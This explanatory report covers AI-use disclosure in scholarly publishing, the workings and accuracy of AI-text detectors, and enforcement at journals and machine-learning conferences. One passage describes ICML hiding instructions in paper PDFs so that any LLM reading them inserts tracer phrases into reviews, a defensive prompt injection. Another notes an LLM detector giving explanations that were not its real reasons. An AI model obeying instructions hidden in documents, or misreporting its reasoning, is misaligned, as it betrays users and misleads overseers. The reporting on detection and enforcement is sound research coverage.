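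Such a record would tell readers more than a list of tools. In the drug trial, a reviewer could question an entry like "AI suggested thirty-day readmissions as the main outcome, and we agreed because the hospital already collects them". The record would be less useful for catching an accidental change of wording, because an author who didn't notice that "returned to hospital" had become "readmissions" wouldn't have recorded a decision. Researchers would also have to do the extra work on every project, including those they never publish. About two-thirds of the researchers in Oxford University Press's survey currently keep no record.

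### A clearer threshold

If most authors are confused about what to declare, journals could start by agreeing on what they require. The JAMA Network updated its guidance in August 2026 to explain when and how authors should disclose particular uses of AI, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). Perlis and colleagues studied an earlier period, so the update's effect on the 6% rate is not yet known.

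An international group supported by COPE, the STM Association and the International Science Council is drafting an AI disclosure standard for all fields. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), its July 2026 draft, would require disclosure when AI "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. Authors would ask whether a colleague in their field would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand the work or assess its reliability. Spellchecking, grammar correction and polishing would generally be exempt if they don't affect the meaning. Many small uses could together require disclosure. The group plans to refine a draft "Vancouver Standard" by early 2027.

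A shared threshold would still require judgement, since "substantively" is no more precise than Oxford University Press's "significant". Glynn wants publishers to stop exempting light editing from disclosure, but the JAMA Network's results suggest that many authors would not disclose it even when asked directly.

The draft also discusses requiring authors to state when they used no AI above the threshold, as many already declare no conflicts of interest. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* already requires a statement from authors who used no AI. Such a rule would at least make every author consider the question. Weaver and colleagues list the objections that it would add work and single out AI as suspicious. The submission forms at BMJ and the JAMA Network already require an answer, with disappointing results, but only the journal sees the answer. Authors might be more careful about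 making a false statement that their co-authors and readers can also see.

Clearer rules would do little to encourage disclosure by authors who already understand the rules but expect to be punished for it. Staiman urges publishers to say plainly whether AI use will affect the review. Journals could go further and show reviewers the disclosure statement only after they have rated the paper. This would work well enough for help with English, which reviewers can judge from the text, but it would be a mistake for AI data analysis, because reviewers need to know what the software did before deciding whether to believe the results.

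## How do AI-text detectors work, and how accurate are they?

Most authors who use AI don't disclose it, so an editor who suspects that a chatbot wrote a manuscript may turn to a detector. Word counts can show how much AI text a whole field contains, but not whether a particular paper contains any. The best detectors now rarely flag prose written without AI, and they catch nearly everything that an LLM writes from a simple prompt. They are much less reliable on human-written prose that AI has polished, which is probably the most common kind of AI use in journals. If few manuscripts are AI-generated, even a low error rate can mean that a large share of the flagged manuscripts were written without AI.

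### Measuring predictability

An LLM mostly picks likely words, so its text should be easy for another LLM to predict. The oldest kind of detector measures this by using an LLM to calculate how probable each word in the document was, given the words before it. The detector then combines these probabilities into one number, called perplexity.

Suppose an LLM assigns the four words of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. This means that, on average, each word was as hard to predict as one of four equally likely words. If the probabilities are 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/16, the product is 1/4,096 and the perplexity is 8. A detector with a threshold of 6 would label the first phrase AI and the second human. Real detectors do the same with hundreds of words.

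This method needs only a sensible threshold and an LLM that reports its probabilities, but it wrongly flags any predictable human text as AI-written. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, point out that this happens with documents that were in the LLM's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. Academic prose can be predictable too. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured the entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) of Czech texts. Human texts, mostly from newspapers and magazines, averaged 3.30, and GPT-4o's versions averaged 2.14. Thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34. A threshold halfway between the first two figures would wrongly flag most of those abstracts.

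Newer statistical detectors try to correct for this. Binoculars, for example, compares the predictions of two related LLMs, so that a phrase isn't treated as a sign of AI writing just because the subject makes it predictable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on documents that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. Four detectors that use simple measures of predictability flagged at least 99.8% of these human texts, while Binoculars flagged almost none. The team converted all the scores to a common scale and applied the same cut-off to each, so the worst detectors would probably have done better with different thresholds.

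### Training a classifier

Other detectors learn the difference between human and AI text from examples. Emi and Spero, who work at the company behind Pangram, report that to train an early version, they started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For a human article about a drug trial, they might have an LLM suggest a title and then write a new article with that title. Because the two articles share a subject, a neural network can't use the topic to tell them apart and has to learn from the writing.

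Most such pairs are so easy that the network soon stops learning from them. The developers therefore run the partly trained network on more human documents to find those it misclassifies as AI-written. They add these documents and new AI versions of them to the training set, then retrain the network. Emi and Spero credit this step with most of the reduction in false positives.

A classifier needs a huge collection of both human and AI text, and its developers have to update it as new LLMs appear. It may also fail on kinds of writing it hasn't seen. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in their Czech collection, and it was right about 99% of the time on similar texts, but it flagged 80% of the thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. A detector that works well on news articles may therefore be useless to a journal.

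The editor also gets a score without any evidence for it. A plagiarism checker can show the passage that an author copied, but a detector can't cite anything that would let someone check its result, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes. Outsiders also disagree about how some commercial detectors work. The research institute Epoch AI says GPTZero, one of Pangram's main competitors, relies on perplexity and how much it varies across a text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes GPTZero as a neural network trained on human and AI writing.

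### Watermarks

A developer can also make its LLM leave a hidden pattern in everything it writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the LLM slightly favours words from one half. The division changes from word to word, so readers don't notice the pattern. Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the favoured words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured halves. The chance of finding 140 or more in such text is less than one in ten million.

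A watermark can therefore have a very low false positive rate, whatever the author's style or first language, but it works only if the developer adds it. The European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI output, including text, since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how providers can comply, using marks that are robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible".

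Even so, watermarks will rarely help a journal. An editor would need a way to check for every developer's mark, and some authors use open models that they can run and modify on their own computers. Rewriting can also weaken a watermark, just as it can help AI text evade other detectors. A manuscript without a watermark may therefore still be AI-generated. A watermark also doesn't show how an author used an LLM, because translating a researcher's Spanish discussion section could leave the same mark as inventing the whole section.

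### Tests in 2023 and 2025

The first detectors released after ChatGPT did badly. In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) tested 14 tools and concluded that they were neither accurate nor reliable.

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test, and taken from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

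The two groups of writers differed in age and assignment as well as language, so the team tested the effect of vocabulary by having ChatGPT edit the essays. Making the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's lowered their average false positive rate to 12%, which means that non-native writers could have reduced their risk of being flagged by using AI. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. Writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, and many of these detectors treated predictability as a sign of AI.

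By 2025, some commercial detectors were much better. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), a University of Maryland study, tested detectors on 150 human magazine and newspaper articles and 150 AI articles with the same titles. Some of the AI articles had been reworded to avoid detection. Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. GPTZero caught 85% and wrongly flagged 0.7%. All three researchers later wrote a paper with Emi of Pangram.

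The majority vote of five people who often used LLMs for writing was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. Four people with little such experience did about as well as guessing and labeled roughly half of the human-written articles as AI. An editor's hunch may be just as unreliable. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, people who had to choose among five degrees of AI involvement were right only 19% of the time.

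Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching versions written by each of four LLMs. Pangram wrongly flagged no more than 0.75% of the human passages in any genre. RoBERTa, an older open classifier, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78%, depending on the genre. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold to give the best results on these same texts, an advantage a journal wouldn't have, but Pangram's results held up at other thresholds. The genres included restaurant reviews, novels and résumés, but no academic writing.

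### Tests on current models and academic prose

Epoch AI tested three detectors as they were in June 2026. It used 495 human passages from before 2022, a third of them scientific, and had three recent LLMs write new passages, either from a simple prompt or in the style of one of the human authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, nearly all of them fiction. With simple prompts, each detector missed at most two of the 297 AI passages. But when the LLMs imitated a particular scientist's style, the detectors missed 24% to 29% of the passages, a far higher share than for imitated fiction.

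In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When an LLM wrote new abstracts from the same articles, Pangram missed 2.6% and GPTZero 15.7%.

General-purpose LLMs have recently become good detectors too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs whether a person or an AI system had written a document, without training them for the task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. Emi co-wrote the paper, as did someone who works at Google DeepMind.

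| Test | Human texts | Pangram: human texts flagged | Pangram: AI texts missed | GPTZero: human texts flagged | GPTZero: AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, articles | 150 | 2% | 2% | 0.7% | 14.7% |
| Jabarian and Imas, six genres | 1,992 | 0–0.75% | 0–2% | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| Epoch AI, scientific passages, simple prompts | 165 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013 to 2015 | 306 | 0% | 2.6% | 0% | 15.7% |
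| Desai and colleagues, mixed genres | 9,687 | 0% | 3% | – | – |

Unlike other detectors, an LLM can also explain its verdict and quote passages as evidence, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before LLMs as proof that a text was human. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, no more verdicts changed than when they ran the same prompt again.

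Detectors with a zero in the table may still make mistakes. If a detector flags none of 165 human texts, its true false positive rate could still be nearly 2%. Larger tests narrow the range. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a test in which Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages, or about 0.01%. The pages were old enough that the researchers treated any flag as an error. In a separate test in languages other than English, Pangram 4 caught only 71% of AI texts.

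Pangram claims even better results, with a false positive rate of 0.0041% for Pangram 4, or about one in 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. For an earlier version, *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 0.02% for English academic writing and 0.01% for biomedical papers. The independent results are compatible with rates this low, but the tests on academic prose are far too small to confirm them.

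The company also says that some kinds of text, including reference sections, bullet points and dense equations, are more likely to produce false positives, and it recommends uploading a Word file rather than a PDF where possible. The warning about equations is relevant to mathematics journals. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector built for mathematics papers, which reads the LaTeX code they are written in. It flagged 0.008% of proofs from 2018, 2019 and 2021, but 17.6% of those posted on arXiv in August 2026.

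Recent papers are harder to use for testing, because nobody knows which ones involved AI. In Karr and colleagues' sample, Pangram flagged 2% of chemistry abstracts and 27% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The researchers see this as evidence that detectors treat disciplines unevenly, and point out that longer and more academic words go with higher scores. But greater use of AI among theologians seems a likelier explanation for most of the gap, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which presumably contained plenty of academic words too.

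### Are detectors still biased against non-native writers?

The best commercial detectors seem to have largely overcome the bias that Liang and colleagues found, at least for people who write without AI. Emi and Spero kept the 91 TOEFL essays out of Pangram's training data and reported that the detector flagged none of them. They also reported that it flagged none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities.

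These are the company's own figures, and independent evidence on academic English is more limited and less reassuring. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on 72 abstracts from before ChatGPT, half of them by authors in English-speaking countries. It reported that the tools' shortcomings disproportionately affected non-native speakers and some disciplines. The sample was small, and GPTZero has changed since. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Many abstracts are under 300 words.

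Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector. Non-native writers' essays were less predictable than native speakers' essays. A small vocabulary makes text easier to predict, but grammatical mistakes make it harder, and in Czech the mistakes had the larger effect because there are so many word endings to get wrong. The bias in English was therefore partly due to the language and to the detectors' reliance on perplexity.

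Some free detectors still make many mistakes with non-native English. Binoculars did well on the editing company's documents, but in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) its accuracy was only 68% on English writing by German and Spanish speakers. Editing by native speakers doesn't reliably help. After such editing of the documents that Park and colleagues studied, the false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% for the detector Fast-DetectGPT but fell from 17% to 8% for another, MAGE. The team had no native writers for comparison, so they couldn't determine how much of the problem is due to language.

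Non-native writers can still be at a disadvantage even if a detector treats everyone's unassisted prose alike, because they have more reason to use AI for translation and polishing. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes an experiment in which an AI system improved the readability of letters to a dermatology journal. Detectors then labelled 75% to 85% of the letters AI-generated, whether the authors came from the United States or from three Asian countries where English isn't the main language. An American author could have avoided being flagged this way by leaving the letter alone, but a Korean author may have had to choose between that risk and awkward English.

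Detectors may also mistake autistic authors' writing for AI, but so far the evidence is anecdotal.

### What "40% AI" means

A detector's percentage can mean several things, none of which is the probability that an author broke a rule. Some tools estimate how likely it is that AI wrote the text, so 40% means that a human author is slightly more likely. Others divide a paper into passages and report how much of the paper they attribute to AI. A tool may also score how heavily AI edited each passage. According to Pangram (2026), its version 3.1 gives every passage a label and a score from 0 to 1. In Pangram 3.3, a score of 0.4 means "lightly AI-assisted".

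Even a score for the amount of AI editing can be the same for very different uses of AI. *MixDetect* (2026) defines this score as the share of the text that AI edited multiplied by how intensively it edited that share. If AI lightly rephrased a whole paper, the score might be 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. If AI wrote the entire discussion section but left most of the paper unchanged, the score could also be 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Many journals would accept the first paper but investigate the second.

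Scores for individual passages aren't always reliable either. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram rated a 2024 French article 93% human, although the article openly included long passages by ChatGPT. Pangram labelled some of those passages as human-written with high confidence. In another trial, sentences changed category when only the surrounding text changed. The essay presents these as individual cases, not as a measure of Pangram's accuracy. Still, one highlighted sentence isn't enough reason for an editor to accuse an author.

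A "mixed" label is also weaker evidence than an "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label was counted. Pangram's rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they included low-confidence results as well.

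### Why edited human prose is the hardest case

An LLM that polishes a person's draft adds some of the same words it uses when writing from scratch. According to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text. But much of the author's wording usually remains, so the result lies somewhere between human and AI writing. How closely it resembles AI writing depends on the draft, the LLM and the instructions.

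Karr and colleagues had an LLM rewrite each abstract to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Karr and colleagues call these edits light, but their prompt asked for prose that sounded more human and didn't limit the LLM to correcting grammar. Proofreading alone would probably produce fewer flags. None of the thresholds they tried on the recent abstracts caught most of the AI-written ones while flagging few of the originals or rewritten versions.

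Even when everyone agrees on how a document was written, whether it counts as AI text can depend on the definition. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through an LLM as AI prose, including a set of documents in which the lightest edit typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing passes a certain threshold, so the researchers left it out of that part of their test. According to The Decoder, Pangram says its newest version can tell lightly polished text from AI-generated text.

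Detectors analyse wording, but journals often care more about who came up with the ideas. Desai and colleagues therefore also asked LLMs to identify where a document's ideas came from. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified the ideas as human in 99% of cases where a person had supplied them and AI had written or polished the prose, and as AI-generated in 89% of fully AI-generated documents. This could eventually help editors distinguish polishing from drafting. However, the sample included stories, news and student essays, and research papers may be harder to classify because a chatbot's hypothesis can look much like a colleague's.

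### How many flags are wrong?

A detector with a 1% false positive rate can be wrong in far more than 1% of its flags if the base rate, or the share of manuscripts that are AI-generated, is low. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 20 are AI-generated. If the detector catches 90% of those, it correctly flags 18. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 980, or about 10. More than a third of the roughly 28 flagged manuscripts were therefore written by humans.

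In general, if b is the base rate, c the share of AI-generated manuscripts that the detector catches and f its false positive rate:

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − b) × f / [(1 − b) × f + b × c]

The table repeats the calculation with a lower false positive rate and with ten times as many AI-generated manuscripts.

| AI-generated manuscripts per 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
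|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 18 | about 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 18 | about 1 | 5% |
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 180 | about 1 | 0.4% |

A detector can therefore be fairly reliable at a journal that receives many AI-generated manuscripts and much less reliable at one that receives few. Editors usually don't know how many they receive, because estimates of AI use based on word counts don't separate papers polished with AI from papers generated by it.

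The number of people affected also depends on how many papers a detector checks. If 2% of arXiv's roughly 40,000 monthly submissions were AI-generated and arXiv checked every submission with a detector that had a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 400 papers a month. At the false positive rate Pangram claims for its latest version, it would wrongly flag one or two.

If an editor runs a second detector to confirm the result, it may repeat the first one's mistake. All seven detectors in the 2023 TOEFL test wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 essays. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have flagged no more than about three. Requiring two detectors to agree also lets more AI text through. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero labelled 108 of 500 articles human that Pangram had labelled AI.

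The calculation so far assumes that people wrote the other 980 manuscripts without AI, which is no longer realistic. If half of those were polished with AI, and the detector flagged 38% of the polished ones, the lowest rate in Karr and colleagues' test, the journal would get about 185 flags for polished manuscripts, 18 for AI-generated ones and five for manuscripts written without AI. Even if lighter polishing reduced the rate to 10%, the detector would flag more than twice as many polished manuscripts as AI-generated ones. *Wutaishan Yanjiu* would count the flags for polished manuscripts as correct, since it refuses all AI polishing. At PLOS, which lets authors use AI to improve clarity without declaring it, most of those flags would be for manuscripts that followed the rules.

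## How do journals, conferences and preprint servers enforce their rules?

A detector can flag a polished manuscript that broke no rule, so many editors use its score only to decide which papers to examine more closely. Before they penalize an author, they usually want evidence that a person can check, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Some machine-learning conferences have been much stricter than journals. In 2026, one rejected 497 papers because their authors had used AI to review other people's work, and another rejected 178 mainly because of their detector scores.

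### What happens to a suspect manuscript

An editor might suspect that a chatbot wrote the drug-trial paper because of a detector's score, a referee's comment, the prose itself or a reference that nobody can find. If the paper is clearly bad, the editor can reject it without settling who wrote it. *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (Reiter, 2026) describes how this works at TACL, a computational linguistics journal that desk-rejects two-thirds of its submissions in some months. An editor spends 10 to 15 minutes on a paper and rejects it if it is hard to understand or very unlikely to be accepted. A second editor checks every desk rejection except those for breaking the format rules. TACL also rejects papers written by LLMs, but its editors verify each case by hand, and Reiter calls it bad practice to reject a paper purely on a detector's score.

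In less obvious cases, the editor can ask authors to explain their paper. Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), tried this in August 2026 with ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected. Jiqizhixin (机器之心, 2026) reports in *AI代写论文露馅？* that one author withdrew, one was too busy to talk and one missed the appointment. Shah met the other seven. Only one could answer every question. Three understood the general idea of their papers but struggled with technical details, and three, all sole authors, couldn't answer basic questions about the problem, the notation or the results. Two of these three later sent written answers, which Pangram scored as 100% AI. The author who had answered every question had made a serious error in a main conclusion, so Shah rejected that paper too but allowed a resubmission.

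These conversations test whether authors can answer for their work, whatever software they used to write it, but Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on them for eight papers. Shah and three colleagues have since designed greCAPTCHA, an automated exam that authors take on their own paper under supervision. They tested it on 31 researchers, who each answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. About 90% of the time, a randomly chosen score on an author's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen one on an unfamiliar paper. The exam could still fail about one genuine author in five, so it isn't accurate enough for a journal to act on alone. Some participants also pointed out that a co-author had done the part they were asked about.

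If the paper has already been published, the editor can correct it, retract it or publish an expression of concern, which warns readers that the paper may be unreliable. COPE's current retraction guidelines make undisclosed AI use a ground for retraction. They replaced a 2019 version in August 2025, according to Journal Metrics. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* refers editors to the COPE guidelines.

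The COPE passage on AI that Retraction Watch quotes sets no minimum amount of use. Read literally, it would let an editor retract a sound paper over an undeclared AI grammar check, if the journal requires authors to declare every use. COPE probably had more serious cases in mind, since its other examples include fraud and identity theft.

Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* includes an unofficial workflow based on COPE's guidance. The workflow reserves corrections for small errors that don't affect the conclusions or involve misconduct. The change from "returned to hospital" to "readmissions" would be hard to classify, because it is a one-word slip that changes the finding.

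COPE recommends an expression of concern when an investigation is likely to take several months, or when the concerns are credible but the editor lacks the information to decide. The editor may later correct or retract the paper or find that it needs no change. If nobody can resolve the concern, the warning can stay permanently.

Some journals have retracted papers in bulk. Enago, which sells editing services, reports in *Retractions are at an all-time high. How can you avoid it?* that *Neurosurgical Review* retracted 129 papers in a single wave. Enago also says that journals retracted or investigated more than 200 papers in 2025 over undisclosed or inappropriate AI use. Even several times that number would be a tiny fraction of the papers that involve AI. When journals retract papers in bulk over organized fraud, COPE now recommends that editors offer a fresh review to authors who may not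 have taken part.

Reliable figures on how often journals act on suspected AI use are hard to find, but several referees and editors have described cases in which a journal did nothing. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Kevin Munger (2026), a political scientist and journal editor, recounts receiving three largely or substantially AI-generated manuscripts to review within two months. All three journals required disclosure, but the authors had disclosed nothing or understated their AI use. When Munger told the editors, they said they would not act, and some said their publisher didn't allow them to enforce the policy formally. Munger judged the manuscripts by eye and may have been wrong about some of them, but the editors apparently didn't dispute his judgement.

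Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* describes a guest editor who received reviews that looked AI-generated. The chief editor said to treat them as genuine unless the reviewers had ticked the box for AI use. The guest editor resigned rather than reject the paper on the strength of those reviews.

Referees who suspect that a manuscript is AI-written also have to decide how much work to put into it. One commenter in *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), on the philosophy website Daily Nous, suggested recommending rejection without writing any comments, because the author might feed them back into the model.

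### Screening at the cancer journals

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) has compared detector results with its authors' disclosures of AI use. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewer comments submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector flagged 0.22% of abstracts and 0.07% of methods sections in manuscripts from before ChatGPT.

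In 2024, the detector flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewer comments. The share of flagged abstracts ranged from 12% to 33% across journals. Authors in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI. In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of 7,177 abstracts.

AACR required authors to disclose AI use when they submitted a manuscript, but fewer than 25% did so, according to the report in *Nature* that Price (2025) quotes in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. This doesn't mean that the rest lied, since the detector couldn't distinguish drafting from editing or translation. Evanko suspects that some feared rejection, according to a news report reposted in *Anyone Seen AI submissions?*

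In one study, manuscripts with AI text were substantially more likely to be rejected before review, wherever their authors worked. The study can't show whether this was because editors disliked the prose or because the research was weaker.

AACR also banned AI from peer review in late 2023. The number of flagged reviewer comments fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year, then began to rise again. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than half, but by their own figures it was about a quarter.

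### Why invented references are stronger evidence than style

An editor who thinks a paragraph sounds like ChatGPT can't prove that ChatGPT wrote it, and the author may simply write that way. A reference to a nonexistent article is easier to check, because anyone can search for the article and an author who is wrongly accused can produce it. An invented reference is also a fault in itself, because it misleads readers whether a chatbot or the researcher made it up, as when a drug-trial paper cites a nonexistent study to support its dose.

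Leftover chatbot phrases are also strong evidence that a paper contains unchecked AI text. Research Information quotes one of arXiv's examples, in which a chatbot offers a summary and asks "would you like me to make any changes?" Unless the paper is about chatbots, such a sentence shows that nobody read the passage carefully before submitting it, though it doesn't show how much of the paper the chatbot wrote. Thomas Dietterich, who heads arXiv's computer science section, concludes that "we can't trust anything in the paper".

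The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) checked references on a large scale for its 2026 meeting. ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* explains that software extracted the references from submissions and looked them up in several databases and on the web. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise the reviews of a group of papers, therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them again. At least three people looked at each paper before ICLR desk-rejected it, and authors could appeal. ICLR desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, a total that includes papers that broke other rules.

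According to Reiter, the shared reviewing system for computational linguistics conferences also recently began using software to find suspect references, which a senior reviewer then checks by hand. A paper with an invented reference is desk-rejected, and its authors may lose their other submissions too.

Checking references can't always show whether AI wrote a paper. An author may have asked a chatbot for one citation and written all the text themselves. Small mistakes in a year or page number can come from the index of an academic search tool, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. Tay found that such tools almost never invent papers, because they retrieve real ones, but they sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. Software that only checks whether a paper exists would miss that error, and so would many reviewers.

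Reference checks are a good way to catch careless authors, but most papers that involve AI would pass them. Jiqizhixin cites a Columbia University study, published in *The Lancet*, which found that about 4 in 10,000 biomedical papers had at least one invented reference in 2023 and about 57 in 10,000 in early 2026. The rise is steep, but the 2026 figure is still only about 0.6% of papers, in a field where AI now has some part in most of them.

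### AI-written reviews at ICLR and ICML

In November 2025, the AI researcher Graham Neubig suspected that AI had written some reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, because they were long, used many bullet points and asked for unusual analyses. He offered a reward on X to anyone who could scan all the conference's papers and reviews for AI text, and Pangram's chief executive replied the next day, according to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). Pangram scanned 75,800 reviews and 19,490 papers. It classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, and over half showed signs of AI use, as Plagiarism Today reported in *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Only 9% of the papers had more than 50% AI content.

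Anyone could run this scan because ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews. At most journals, authors who suspect that AI wrote their reviews can see only those reviews, so they cannot tell how common the problem is.

In *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, the conference promised to desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use and to penalize careless reviewers, in some cases by rejecting their own submissions. Because detectors make mistakes, it would act against a paper only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. According to the retrospective, ICLR ran two detectors on every review and notified area chairs when both called a review entirely AI-generated, which the chairs then considered alongside other signs of poor quality. ICLR will remove reviewers who are repeatedly flagged for poor reviews from its pool,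 but it chose not to punish those who had used an LLM to help write a reasonable review.

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let reviewers choose between a policy that banned LLMs entirely and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred the second policy had to work under the first. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how the organizers caught reviewers who broke the ban.

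They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF instead of using an ordinary detector. The instruction was for any LLM to include two phrases in its review, picked at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. A human reader wouldn't see it, but a reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and copied the answer would probably submit a review with both phrases in it. The list allows almost 29 billion ordered pairs, so a reviewer would hardly ever use the right pair by chance. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. People also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was mentioning it.

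ICML's organizers found and deleted 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written with LLMs by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use them. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions.

This evidence is much stronger than a detector score, but it catches only the most careless reviewers. Anyone who knew about the hidden text could remove it, and its existence became public early in the review period. Reviewers could also rewrite the chatbot's answer, and some LLMs don't follow hidden instructions. The penalty affected co-authors too, who may not have known that a colleague had broken the rule. If a journal or another conference asks, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows ICML to share the names of people who violate its ethics rules.

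Journals could use the same method to catch reviewers who use AI, but not authors, because it depends on giving people a file with hidden instructions. Reiter warns that a paper may be desk-rejected if its author hides instructions in it, even if only to expose an AI-written review.

### A conference that relied on detector scores

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. For 2026, the track required people to write most of each paper and allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes. The chairs believe that AI-generated text can depart from what the authors meant, and that reviewers then have to check it (NeurIPS, 2026, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*).

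The chairs scored each paper by the share of its passages that Pangram classified as AI-generated. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the papers scored at least 90%. With passages of about 100 words, only 12.7% did. Shorter passages made the detector less likely to flag a long, mostly human passage because of a little AI text, but also made it miss more AI text. Of ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write, all scored 100% with the usual passages, but only seven scored at least 90% with the shorter ones.

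The chairs used the shorter passages and rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions:

- 77 scored at least 90%.
- 79 scored at least 80% and raised another concern, such as an author who had submitted several papers alone or had another paper rejected.
- 22 scored at least 50%, although the authors had declared no AI use or made no declaration.

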